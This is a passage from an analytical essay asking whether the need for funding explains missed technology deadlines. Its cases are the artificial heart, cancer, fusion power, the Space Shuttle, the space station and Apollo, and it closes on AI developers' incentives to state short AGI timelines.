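If the need for money drove the dates, the same person should have been more hopeful with funders than in private. Shannon comes closest to this pattern, because he backed the heart program in public while telling his superiors that total replacement was not feasible, but he gave no date to either audience. Lederberg did the opposite of what this explanation predicts, and Nixon gave much the same warning to everyone. For DeBakey and Farber, whose optimism mattered most, public statements alone cannot show whether they were less hopeful in private.

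If overpromising to win funding caused the missed deadlines, people who needed the money should also have given earlier dates than equally informed people who didn't. Forecasts for the artificial heart don't clearly show this pattern. Lederberg had no obvious stake in the funding, yet he named the same year as NIH's planners, which was also the latest year in DeBakey's range. He was a geneticist and may have repeated what heart specialists told him, but the fact that an outsider believed the date suggests that much of the optimism about the heart was sincere and widely shared after the successes of the space program.

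Cancer supports the funding account better than the artificial heart does. In the same statement in which he called the heart feasible, Lederberg told Congress that researchers did "not yet have the basic scientific information" for a broad technological attack on cancer. He was not a pessimist by temperament, and he joined Yarborough's panel in 1970, so he may have thought the science had improved by then. But Spiegelman was making much the same objection in 1971. The 1976 date came from lobbyists and politicians who wanted a larger budget, while at least some well-informed scientists thought the field was not ready. Lasker and Yarborough may nevertheless have believed everything they said.

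Finally, dates should move later once people are penalized for missing them. After the disappointment of the 1970s, cancer goals mostly became more distant and more modest. Rooney's resolution allowed six years for the conquest of cancer. The National Cancer Institute later allowed 16 years to halve the death rate, the American Cancer Society 19 years from the day it set its goal, and Biden 25. Von Eschenbach's promise is the exception. The later dates may reflect fear of another backlash, or people may have learned that six years was far too short. They also make a penalty less likely, because an official who sets a goal 25 years away will almost certainly have left office before it is due.

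## Fusion: dates that depended on a budget

In 1976, American fusion planners published a separate date for each of several budgets, whereas the campaigns for the artificial heart and a cancer cure tied their dates to money only loosely. Fusion power would come from joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does, in a gas heated to roughly a hundred million degrees. When forecasters predict its arrival, they may mean breakeven, when the fuel releases as much energy as it took to heat it; a demonstration plant, which would supply electricity to the grid; or a commercial plant, which would do so at a price that power companies would pay.

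### Forecasts since the 1950s

Lyman Spitzer, a Princeton physicist, persuaded the Atomic Energy Commission to pay for fusion research in 1951. According to IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), he expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible and, if it was, to have effectively a prototype power reactor running within a decade. His largest machine was meant to reach 100 million degrees but reached only one million. Spitzer needed the Commission's money, but he also had reason to be optimistic, because physicists had built the first fission reactor only four years after discovering fission.

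In February 1968, David Rose, a nuclear engineer at MIT, predicted that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints the original Science News item, headlined "Power within 30 years". Rose had allowed up to 35 years, five more than the headline. No fusion plant supplies the grid 58 years later, so even his latest date has a slip ratio of at least 1.7.

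There is an old joke that fusion is always 30 years away. Drawing on 60 years of work in the field, Turchi (2022) recalls in *Fusion power's future* that the reactor was 10 years away when the research programs were 10 years old, and 20 years away when they were 20 years old. This is one physicist's memory, and Rose's forecast does not fit it, since the American program was only 17 years old in 1968.

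Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, counted forecasts more systematically. They searched three academic databases for phrases such as "years away", followed up references, and found 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that estimated how many years away fusion energy was. Where a publication gave a range, they used its midpoint. The table shows the median estimate for each decade, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

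| Decade | Years to a demonstration plant | Years to a commercial plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 15 (1) | 30 (2) |
| 1990s | None found | 47.5 (4) |
| 2000s | 27.5 (6) | 50 (8) |
| 2010s | 30 (5) | 30 (9) |
| 2020–2022 | 19 (11) | 28 (3) |

Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is wrong. They write that scientists in 1993 said fusion was 19.3 years away and now say 17.8. Those figures seem to come from a curve fitted to their collection of forecasts for demonstration plants, which included only one from before 2000. About a dozen of their entries are not forecasts, because the writer was only repeating the joke. Leaving those out makes little difference to the pattern for commercial plants, where the median forecast rises from 45 years in the 1990s to 50 in the 2000s, then falls to about 28 and then 23.

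If scientists were keeping to their dates, the expected wait for fusion would shrink by ten years every decade. Takeda and colleagues calculate straight-line trends in which it shrank by only 2.5 years a decade for demonstration plants and 4.3 for commercial ones, so the expected dates moved later by about 7.5 and 5.7 years a decade. Neither trend is statistically significant. Since the 2000s, the expected date of a commercial plant seems to have moved slightly earlier, from the mid-2050s to about 2050, though only three recent forecasts support this.

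The count does not separate people who needed money from those who did not, so it cannot show whether they gave earlier dates. Takeda has a professional stake in fusion. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away* identifies him as chief strategist of a Japanese fusion startup. But he and his colleagues printed every quotation they used, so readers can redo the count.

### The 1976 plan

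The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) ran the American fusion program in the mid-1970s. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) describes five paths, called Logics. The planners explained that others would decide how badly the country needed fusion and how much to spend on it, so the program needed a plan for each possible decision. The costs below run from fiscal year 1978 until the demonstration reactor starts, in constant 1978 dollars.

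| Path | Pace | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | No total given |
| Logic II | Moderately expanding | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | About 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Except for the crash program, Logic V, the faster paths were cheaper because the government would run the laboratories for fewer years. Choosing Logic IV over Logic II would deliver fusion 12 years sooner and save $1.5 billion, but only if the work finished on time. By 1993, Logic IV's laboratories would cost $682 million a year to operate and equip, so a delay of just over two years would cancel the saving. In 1979 the Department of Energy, which had absorbed ERDA, gave Congress new estimates in which the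 faster path cost slightly more.

The dates depended on early results as well as funding. Under Logic III, the planners set a reference date of 1998 for a reactor based on the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber that was then the leading design. With the same funding policy, they expected the reactor in 1995 if early results were good and in 2005 if they were disappointing. If the results were poor, they would reassess the program and set no date.

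The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, later published the program's actual budgets along with price indexes. The comparison below uses those budgets, converted to millions of 1978 dollars.

| Fiscal year | Actual budget | Logic II | Logic III | Logic IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 329 | 291 | 430 | 520 |
| 1981 | 290 | 386 | 648 | 911 |
| 1983 | 279 | 389 | 715 | 836 |
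| 1985 | 230 | 415 | 686 | 1,106 |
| Total, 1978–1986 | 2,500 | 3,400 | 5,600 | 7,600 |

In 1978 and 1979 Congress provided slightly more than Logic II required. Over the first five years it provided about 90 percent of Logic II's budget, but by 1986 the program was getting little more than a third of what Logic II required that year. The program never received as much as Logic III called for.

### Excuses and evidence

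Fusion researchers often cite this gap in their defense. Dean's *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) compares Logic III with the budgets that followed. Dean chaired the committee that wrote the 1976 plan, so he is defending his own work. He points out that Congress adopted the plan's goal in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980, which called for a demonstration plant around the end of the century, but never funded it. In 1990, an official panel likewise recommended a target of 2025 for a demonstration plant and assumed that the annual budget would rise to $620 million by 1996, but Congress provided $244 million in 1996.

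Dean is right that nobody can call the 1998 date wrong merely because it passed, but nobody can call it right either. Without the money, there would have been no reactor by then whether the date was honest or inflated, so the missed deadline doesn't show which it was.

A conditional date is also safe to offer a funder, because the advocate breaks no promise if the money never comes. It is safest when no funder is likely to provide the required budget. Logic III would have cost more than $1 billion a year by the mid-1990s, about three times the 1978 budget. The planners probably did not mean to exploit this, because they also offered a cheaper path with a later date.

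The unmet condition then becomes an argument for the next request. Paz-Soldan, in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, writes that for decades the field received "sub-critical" funding. Paz-Soldan directs Columbia University's fusion research center. He now sees a credible path to pilot plants on a "decadal timescale", which he says is not a promise of fusion in exactly ten years and still depends on sustained investment. He may be right about both the past and the future, but someone who had always been too optimistic could say the same. (AI developers could not use this defense so easily, because much of the money they wanted has arrived.)

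Some fusion dates were partly tested. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that it might prove fusion scientifically feasible by 1980 if it had enough money. The annual fusion budget then rose about sixfold after inflation between 1972 and 1977. The Commission's successors used much of the increase to build the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, which was designed to reach breakeven. It started up in 1982, about a year later than ERDA had planned in 1976, and closed in 1997 without reaching breakeven. A similar European machine came closer, producing 16 million watts of fusion power from 24 million watts of heating. The builders predicted the construction time fairly well but were much too hopeful about how the hot gas would behave. The Commission never said how much money was enough, so its defenders can argue that the budget still fell short.

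Later projects also missed their dates despite getting far more money than their planners had first requested. Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, recounts that the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California, cost at least $4 billion instead of $1 billion. In 2004 Dean reported that the facility aimed to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010, but it first did so in December 2022, a slip ratio of about 3. ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, was supposed to produce its first plasma (the hot gas in which fusion occurs) in 2020. By the time its estimated cost had reached 20 billion euros, four times the original figure, its managers had moved the date to 2025, which they also missed. These delays suggest that a larger budget would not have been enough to keep the 1976 dates, but they don't prove that a properly funded program would have failed, because both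 projects may have needed more money than their planners admitted at the start.

Worldwide spending offers a rougher test. IFP puts it at nearly $1.3 billion a year in the early 1980s, or over $800 million in 1978 dollars, which is more than Logic III required in those years. Nobody built a demonstration plant by 1998 with that money either. But Europe, Japan and the United States each built a large tokamak for much the same purpose, so the money achieved less than it could have in one coordinated program.

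### What Congress did with the dates

After the 1971 testimony that 1980 was possible, Congress gave the fusion program more money than the president had requested. Rowberg (2000), who reviews 42 years of committee reports for the Congressional Research Service in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, says Congress did so on the basis of that testimony. This is the most direct evidence that an early fusion date won money, but it is difficult to establish whether officials chose their dates for that purpose.

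Announcing a delay could also lead to more funding. In 1974 the Commission told Congress that it could not have a demonstration reactor ready before the late 1990s, although it had earlier said the mid-1990s. The committee in charge told the Commission to speed up, and Congress appropriated 16 percent more than the president had requested. In 1976 the committee heard that the reactor would not be ready until 2005 to 2010. It called this delay "unacceptable" and demanded a return to the late 1990s, and Congress appropriated 9 percent more than requested.

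The agency gained money when it admitted to a delay, although the simplest version of the funding account predicts that it would lose money. The committee apparently thought more funding could make up the lost years. In 1976 the committee insisted on the earlier date, while the administration preferred to spend less and wait. When a date depends on funding, officials can ask for money by warning of a delay, without promising anything they don't believe.

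Because fusion dates depended on budgets, it is also harder to catch anyone giving different dates to different audiences. In 1976, ERDA's planners worked out a detailed path to a reactor in 1998, while Congress was hearing 2005 or later. Each date assumed a different budget, so the same person could honestly have given both, and the discrepancy does not by itself show an overpromise. A fair comparison would need two dates from one speaker for the same budget.

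Congress was less generous when fusion seemed much further away. In 1984 the Department of Energy said that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away. The House Appropriations Committee expressed concern and recommended cutting $64 million from the request, and the program received 11 percent less than the president had sought. Rowberg thinks that the prospect of paying for another 40 or 50 years was probably a major reason Congress later turned the program towards basic science. Oil prices could instead explain the whole pattern, since Congress was generous after the 1973 embargo and lost interest in energy research once the crisis ended in the 1980s.

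The fusion program dropped its dates when Congress stopped asking for a power plant. AIP's *Department of Energy FY94 Budget* (1993) reports that the department's April 1993 budget request still listed a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by about 2040. For 1996, Congress cut the budget by a third and told the department to abandon its schedule and concentrate on the underlying science. The department's advisers then drew up a program with no target date, and a White House budget official said in 1999 that his office judged fusion by its scientific excellence. The department therefore seems to have set dates largely because its funder wanted them. Dates set for that reason were not necessarily too early, and after such a cut the researchers may have been unable to give an honest one.

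### Dates for investors

Private companies now make the most ambitious forecasts, and they make them while raising money. A chart that Paz-Soldan reproduces shows total investment since 2000 reaching about $1 billion by 2020 and about $7 billion by 2024. Several companies' early dates have already passed. Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*, collects them from press reports and an earlier critic:

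- Helion predicted, around 2014, that it would reach breakeven by 2017.
- TAE, which started in about 1998 under the name Tri Alpha, said it would produce a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020.
- Lockheed Martin said in 2014 that it would have a small prototype within five years and a commercial product within ten.

None of them has delivered. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* reported in September 2026 that not even an experimental fusion reactor was operating. General Fusion's date has not yet arrived. The company wrote on its website about powering homes and businesses "by the 2030s". Manheimer quotes this claim in *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development perceptions and misperceptions* (2022) and dismisses it as a pipe dream.

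By then, Helion was advertising that it had attracted $2.2 billion and TAE about $1 billion. Both had already missed the dates above, and investors funded them anyway. This fits the idea that advocates expect little punishment for being late, but it does not show that the early dates attracted the money. Commonwealth Fusion Systems had raised $1.8 billion with a newer approach, and Manheimer's list shows no comparable record of missed dates for it.

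Manheimer picked these quotations because the dates had passed. Companies with cautious early forecasts would not appear in his list, so it cannot show how late fusion companies usually are. He also has a stake in the argument. He wants governments to pursue fusion breeding, which would use fusion to make fuel for ordinary nuclear reactors, and he worries that when the startups fail, the public program will fail too.

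Firms' current dates make a fairer comparison, because publicly funded programs have published dates for similar plants. Takeda and colleagues cite a 2022 industry survey in which three-quarters of companies expected to generate fusion power in the 2030s. The public programs' dates were mostly later. The British aimed for 2040, an American advisory panel proposed a pilot plant by 2040, and European and Japanese researchers expected demonstration plants in the 2050s. The firms' dates were therefore between a few years and about twenty years earlier.

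The need to attract investors could explain that difference, but so could the way firms work. Many plan smaller machines that they hope to build and improve quickly. They can also take more risk. ERDA's planners noted in 1976 that a program could aim for an earlier date on the same budget if it moved to each new machine with less research and fewer proven results. An investor who backs several companies can accept that most will fail, while a government with one large project cannot take that risk. The founders of fusion companies are also presumably people who already thought fusion was close, like the settlers in Quiggin's argument.

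Lockheed's forecast fits poorly with the funding explanation. A large defense contractor could pay for a small research project itself, yet it gave a date as early as any startup's. It may have wanted partners or publicity, or its engineers may have believed in their design. Skepticism also comes from people with no rival project to promote. The Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), updated in January 2026, disputes the "breathless publicity" suggesting that commercial fusion could arrive within 10 to 20 years.

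A newer source of funding may help distinguish between these explanations. Paz-Soldan describes a federal program that pays fusion companies only when they reach agreed technical targets. A company in that program has less to gain from promising an early date it cannot meet. If it gives the government later dates than it gives investors for the same machine and budget, the need to raise money would be the most likely reason for the difference.

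## Space programs: the Shuttle, the space station and Apollo

Fusion planners could blame Congress for their missed dates, because it never paid for the program they had described. That defense is weaker for the Space Shuttle, the reusable spacecraft that NASA flew from 1981 to 2011, because NASA received most of the development money it had requested. The Shuttle's former manager also later told investigators what he had really expected of it, so we can compare his account with what was promised. NASA had met its most famous deadline earlier, when it landed astronauts on the moon in 1969.

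### The case for fifty flights a year

NASA wanted to follow the moon landings with a 12-person space station by 1975, much larger stations later, and expeditions to Mars. The Shuttle would carry crews and supplies to the stations. President Nixon rejected these plans and wanted to cut NASA's budget as far as politics allowed. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), this left the Shuttle as the only crewed program NASA could hope to start, but with no stations to visit. The Board traced the loss of the shuttle Columbia and its crew partly to the way NASA had won approval for the Shuttle program.

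The White House budget office doubted that human spaceflight was worth its cost, so NASA argued that the Shuttle would save money. A single reusable vehicle would launch every American military, scientific and commercial satellite. In June 1970 NASA hired the consulting firm Mathematica to study the economics. *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System* (Heiss and Morgenstern, 1972) presented the results.

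The economic case depended on how often the Shuttle flew, because each flight had to repay part of the development cost. Suppose development costs $5.15 billion and each flight saves $20 million compared with a disposable rocket. Over ten years, ignoring interest, the Shuttle breaks even at

5,150 / (20 × 10) ≈ 26 flights a year

At 50 flights a year, the Shuttle saves almost $5 billion overall, and at 10 it loses more than $3 billion. The $20 million figure is invented, but the blog post *The Space Shuttle Decision Revisited* (2011) quotes an analysis that put the real break-even point at around 25 flights a year. NASA's case assumed 50, which it could reach only by including the military's satellites.

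In May 1971 the budget office told NASA to expect at most $5 billion over five years for any new vehicle. *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999) describes how NASA's George Low responded by offering to keep Shuttle spending below $1 billion a year. Low later called this the only approach that could have convinced the office. At the start of 1972, NASA's leaders told the White House that they could develop the Shuttle for $5.15 billion and fly it for $7.7 million a flight. Nixon announced his approval on January 5.

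The table uses the Board's figures, with costs in 1971 dollars.

| | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | $5.15 billion | $5.9 billion |
| First launch | March 1978 | April 1981 |
| Flights per year | 50 | 9 in 1985, the busiest year |
| Cost per flight | $7.7 million | $52.9 million |
| Preparation between flights | 10 working days | 67 days by late 1985 |

NASA came within 15 percent of its estimate for the Shuttle's development cost, but each flight cost almost seven times what it had estimated. Officials could check development spending every year, while nobody could check the cost per flight for at least a decade. We would expect this difference if people overpromise more when their promises can't be checked soon. But the cost per flight was also harder to predict, because nobody had operated a reusable spacecraft before.

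NASA also kept development costs down partly by accepting more expensive flights. The budget office imposed a ceiling of $5.5 billion, and NASA chose solid-fuel boosters largely because they cost less to develop than liquid-fuel ones, although it expected them to cost more to operate. In January 1986, a joint in one of those boosters failed, destroying the shuttle Challenger.

### What the program manager expected

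Robert Thompson, who managed the Shuttle program from 1970 to 1981, testified to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) that Mathematica had discovered that "the more you flew, the cheaper it got per flight", so the people in Washington "added as many flights as they could". He said that anyone reasonable knew the Shuttle would not fly 50 times a year, that "we never thought you'd ever get above 10 or 12", and that the low costs per flight "were never real".

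If managers expected 10 or 12 flights a year, that was less than half the break-even rate, and NASA's economic case failed by their own estimates. Thompson was speaking three decades later, when the Shuttle's low flight rate was well known, and people tend to remember having foreseen what happened. But he also said that NASA had built the factory for the Shuttle's disposable fuel tanks with room to grow to at most 24 a year, a detail that does not depend on his memory of what he believed. Each flight used up one tank, so the factory could not have supported half the promised rate without further expansion.

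Thompson also offered a more innocent explanation for the low cost-per-flight figures. They were meant for comparing designs, so they left out costs that any design would have, such as the control center. Leaving out those costs is misleading only if someone presents the figures as the price of a launch.

The low flight rate could account for most of the rest. The Board puts the cost of a flight in 1985 at about $140 million in that year's dollars. If that was the average for the year's nine flights, the program cost about $1.26 billion that year. Spread over 50 flights, that would be $25 million each, or about $9.5 million in 1971 dollars, which is not far above the promised $7.7 million. This estimate is an upper limit on the effect of the flight rate, because 41 more flights would have required more spending on tanks, fuel and staff.

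*Explaining Thirty Years Of Fudge* (Moomaw, 2003) goes slightly too far in treating the testimony as proof of "deliberate, flat-out dishonesty" towards Congress. Thompson attributed the flight rate to Mathematica and the officials in Washington who had hired it, and he didn't say whether he had told NASA's leaders that the rate was absurd. As with the transit forecasts that Wachs investigated, the person who knew the number was wrong may not have been the person who presented it. But it is hard to believe that NASA's leaders never learned what their program manager expected.

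### The margin that the budget office removed

Thompson assigned the blame for the launch date differently. He said NASA's leaders took Nixon a one-page letter written in December 1971. It put the Shuttle's cost at $5.15 billion and its first flight in 1979 if everything went perfectly. But it also included a request for a reserve of $1 billion and 18 months, because problems always arise, and gave early 1981 as the probable date of the first flight.

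The budget office accepted the lower cost and the earlier date but refused the reserve, saying it never budgeted for contingencies. When Thompson complained, NASA's comptroller told him, "Shut up. You got your program."

The Shuttle first flew in April 1981, and its development cost less than the total of $6.15 billion that the letter had requested. On this account, NASA's engineers forecast accurately, and the funder turned their forecast into an overpromise. Because it had its funding, NASA then accepted a schedule that its own manager thought unrealistic.

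Thompson was defending his own record, and the Board gives the original launch date as March 1978, at least a year before the earliest date he remembered. Measured from Nixon's approval, the slip ratio is 1.5 if NASA promised March 1978 and about 1 if it promised early 1981. The letter would show which date NASA offered.

### Whether the promised savings won approval

The Board writes that many of the budget office's staff knew NASA's economic studies were too optimistic, much as the investors in Stein's model know that managers inflate profits. Nixon wanted jobs in important states in an election year and was apparently not interested in the savings. James Fletcher, the head of NASA, had also written to the White House that it was "unthinkable" for other countries to have people in space while the United States did not. Heiss and Morgenstern dated their final report January 31, more than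 three weeks after Nixon's announcement, although NASA already had earlier results.

NASA therefore emphasized savings to officials who cared about costs, and national prestige to the president's staff. This suggests that it chose its arguments to suit the audience. It doesn't show that NASA needed to promise 50 cheap flights, since Nixon might have approved the Shuttle anyway.

The promised savings may have mattered more in Congress. Moomaw recalls that after the loss of Challenger, an unnamed former NASA official explained the exaggerated flight rate to Time: "We hated to do it, but we were getting SO many votes." If accurate, the quotation comes close to admitting that NASA exaggerated the rate to win votes, but it is anonymous and second-hand.

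NASA had included the military's satellites in its projection of 50 Shuttle flights a year, and the need to launch them later protected the program. By 1979 the Shuttle was late and thought to be $1 billion over budget, so President Jimmy Carter had his staff review whether to continue. They decided to go on, largely because the Shuttle would launch the satellites needed to verify an arms treaty with the Soviet Union. NASA suffered little for being late because other parts of the government had come to depend on the Shuttle.

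In March 1979, NASA flew Columbia from the factory in California to the launch site in Florida with 6,000 of its 30,000 heat-resistant tiles missing. The Board says this allowed NASA to appear on schedule for its launch date. Columbia did not launch for another two years.

The Board concluded that NASA's greatest compromise concerned "the premise of the vehicle itself", because the agency had promised a craft that could fly often and almost on demand. It also found that pressure to keep to the flight schedule had led managers to accept parts that performed below specification. An overpromise made to win funding can therefore do harm long after the money arrives, if staff try to keep it.

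### The space station

NASA made another doubtful claim about the Shuttle while it was seeking approval for a space station. In July 1982, after only four flights, President Ronald Reagan declared the Shuttle "fully operational". The Board attributes the early declaration to European competition for commercial launches and to NASA's hope for quick approval of the station, which would not go ahead while the Shuttle still counted as experimental. The claim was about the Shuttle's current status rather than a future date, but it was meant to help win funding for the next program.

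In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan directed NASA to build a permanently crewed space station within a decade, and NASA estimated the cost at $8 billion. It redesigned the station several times as the estimates rose. By 1993 it had spent more than $8 billion without launching any part of the station, and President Bill Clinton ordered a cheaper design. Russia then joined the project. The first module reached orbit in November 1998, after about 1.5 times the planned decade, and the first resident crew arrived two years later, after about 1.7 times.

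These figures are weak evidence of motive. NASA needed a price that a reluctant White House would accept, which gave it a reason to estimate low, but the delay also came from repeated redesigns and the addition of a new partner. No evidence as direct as Thompson's testimony shows what the station's planners privately expected.

According to SpaceRef's *Understanding Columbia and Fixing NASA*, the budget office insisted in 1994 that any overrun on the station come out of the money for human spaceflight instead of NASA's budget as a whole. The Shuttle was the only other large program in that category, so it bore much of the cost of mistakes on the station. Such a rule gives station managers little reason to estimate more carefully. NASA's Inspector General later heard in interviews about an expectation that the agency will find money for a project in trouble, and station managers who share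 it have even less reason to be careful.

### How Apollo got its date

On May 25, 1961, President John Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the moon by the end of the decade. Neil Armstrong stepped onto the moon in July 1969, about five months before the deadline, which gives a slip ratio just under 1.

NASA's staff had estimated dates for a landing before anyone had approved one. Robert Seamans, then NASA's general manager, recalls in a memoir published by NASA that a study group led by George Low gave its estimates in February 1961. The group expected a landing in 1968 or 1969 if astronauts could join spacecraft in orbit, and in 1970 or 1971 if they needed a single giant rocket. Kennedy's deadline fell within that range.

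The pressure for an earlier date came from politicians. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Representative David King asked Seamans whether NASA could reach the moon by 1967, whatever the cost. Seamans had just given a target of 1969 or 1970, but he replied that 1967 "may very well be achievable".

A draft of Kennedy's speech set 1967 as the date for a Moon landing. James Webb, the head of NASA, saw the draft a few days before the speech and called the speechwriter, Ted Sorensen, to object to such a bold deadline. They compromised on "within the decade", which is partly why Apollo met its deadline. If the 1967 date had stood, Apollo would have been more than a year and a half late and taken about 1.2 times as long as promised.

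Webb did not think of the final date as an engineering forecast either. In LBJ Presidential Library's *Interview I* (1969), he called Kennedy's statement "a President's prerogative to bid for support". So even the date NASA met was part of an appeal for money. Unlike the Shuttle's flight rate, it was a target the staff believed they could achieve.

The prospect of an earlier moon landing does not seem to have won Apollo its funding. On March 22, 1961, NASA asked Kennedy for an extra $200 million and told him it could move the landing from 1973 to 1970. He approved about $126 million and put off the decision on a new spacecraft. After Gagarin's flight, the Soviet lead persuaded him to approve the whole lunar program, although NASA's forecast had barely changed.

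### The administrator's discount

Apollo's early cost estimates look much more like the Shuttle's. The table lists the main estimates, but they don't all include the same things, so only the large gaps between them mean much.

| Who and when | Cost of a moon landing |
|---|---|
| President Eisenhower's science adviser, December 1960 | $26–38 billion |
| Low's study group at NASA, February 1961 | $7 billion |
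| Webb's staff, 1961 | $10 billion, then $13 billion |
| Webb to Congress, 1961 | More than $20 billion |
| Direct spending, 1960–1973 | $20.6 billion |
| Total lunar effort | $28 billion |

The people who wanted to fly the mission gave by far the lowest figure, and an adviser outside NASA gave the highest. Overpromising to win funding would produce this pattern, although the adviser served a president who wanted to spend little on space. Low's group also left out the Gemini flights, on which astronauts would practice joining spacecraft in orbit, and allowed too little for buildings and operations.

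Webb's increase to the Apollo cost estimate is the best-known part of the story. According to *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, which draws on a biography by Piers Bizony, Webb rejected his staff's estimate of $10 billion because it assumed that "everything's going to work every time". They came back with $13 billion, and Webb told Congress that Apollo would cost more than $20 billion. He later explained that he had "put an administrator's discount on it". In other versions, Webb gave the higher figure to the White House.

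The anecdote is second-hand and perhaps too neat, but *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* confirms that NASA's initial public estimates were about $20 billion. The Planetary Society's *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* puts direct spending at $20.6 billion. If Webb meant his estimate to cover everything, it was still too low, because The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives a total of $28 billion.

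Webb seems to have thought that asking for more money later would be worse than asking for a lot at the start. In late 1962 Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, wanted to ask Congress for an extra $400 million. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* explains that Webb refused because he did not want to risk NASA's support in Congress. Webb said in his 1969 interview that Congress cuts a budget more readily if it knows the agency can come back for more within a month. An official who expects later requests to weaken the agency's position in Congress has good reason to pad the first one.

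### Why Apollo kept its date

Apollo missed its internal target. In 1962 Webb offered Kennedy a choice of landing dates, each with a budget for the next two fiscal years: $9.9 billion for late 1967, $10.3 billion for mid-1967, or $11.6 billion for late 1966. He warned that the 1966 date did not rest on detailed plans. The landing came more than a year and a half after the latest of these dates. NASA used most of the roughly two-year margin it had kept between its working schedule and its public deadline, partly because a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967.

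The budget office refused the Shuttle a similar margin of 18 months. In 1961 the Soviet Union had alarmed Congress, and members like King wanted speed at any price, so Webb could quote a high cost and a cautious date without losing the program. In 1971 NASA faced a president who wanted to cut its budget and officials who doubted the value of human spaceflight. NASA gave more realistic figures when it had less need to persuade, which is good evidence for the funding explanation, even though the two programs had different leaders and technology.

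Apollo also had a goal that NASA could not redefine. NASA could call the Shuttle operational after four flights, but Apollo had to land people on the moon, in front of television cameras. Webb would have taken much of the blame for a failure, which fits the theory that people give later dates when being late would hurt them more than an early promise would help them. But he left NASA in 1968, before the landing, just as Fletcher left in 1977, before the Shuttle flew. Neither man could be sure of still being in office at his deadline, so fear of personal blame does not fully explain Webb's caution.

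The deadline helped protect Apollo's budget. Seamans recalls that Webb repeatedly told congressional committees that even a small cut would make a landing within the decade impossible. In 1966 Charles Schultze, President Lyndon Johnson's budget director, proposed delaying the landing to save money, according to The Space Review's *Astronauts, guns, and butter*. NASA's budget had already begun to fall by then, but the landing still happened on time. Webb probably exaggerated how much the date depended on full funding. Officials who need money can exaggerate the effect of a cut even when the deadline is realistic.

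How much of the technology already existed may also matter more than money and honest scheduling. Low's group had concluded that a Moon landing required no inventions or breakthroughs, and the main rocket engines were already under development in 1961. The Shuttle, however, needed the first reusable heat shield and the first reusable high-pressure hydrogen engines. One historian estimates that problems with the engines and the tiles each delayed it by about a year, and that budget cuts added another.

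Even Apollo's contractors, who had to compete for their work, gave low first estimates. NASA chose North American Aviation to build the main spacecraft in November 1961. By the following spring, as the two sides settled the details of the contract, the company's estimate had risen well above its original proposal. Some of that increase may reflect changes that NASA requested, but the company also no longer had to compete for the contract.

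## What AI developers gain and lose by stating short timelines

Apollo's contractors competed for a single customer, while AI developers compete for investors all over the world and for far more money. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Six months earlier Jack Clark, one of its founders, had said there was a 60 percent or greater chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

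Clark was forecasting a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. People in the field call an early predicted date for AGI a short timeline.

### Who pays for a near date

Shareholders pay AI developers the most for short timelines. Profits that arrive sooner are worth more today, and the first company to build AGI might take business from all the others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that about 956 million of the shares in the IPO were new, and that Anthropic sold them at $83 each. If talk of powerful AI within a few years raised that price by a tenth, it brought Anthropic more than $7 billion.

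Anthropic's AGI forecast may not have raised its share price at all, because investors could also look at sales. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, against $2.5 billion a year earlier. Someone who expected AGI never to arrive could still have wanted the shares. But the sales and the forecast are hard to separate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", or getting AI to do the research that produces better AI. He writes that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

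Lenders would earn nothing extra from AGI in 2028, because a bondholder gets the same interest however well the company does. They care instead about whether revenue will grow fast enough to pay the company's bills. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could increase the risk of default.

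Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity once all of it is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $37 billion a year, more than half of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. A supplier that builds data centers for such a customer is relying on the customer's growth forecast, much as a lender does.

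Recruits commit their careers to a developer, and many take part of their pay in shares. A researcher who thinks AGI is three years away has good reason to join a laboratory now instead of finishing a doctorate. Governments can offer contracts, electricity, permission to build and help against foreign competitors. A near date may make waiting look dangerous to a government, as the Soviet lead in space did before Apollo.

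### Taylor's argument and the replies

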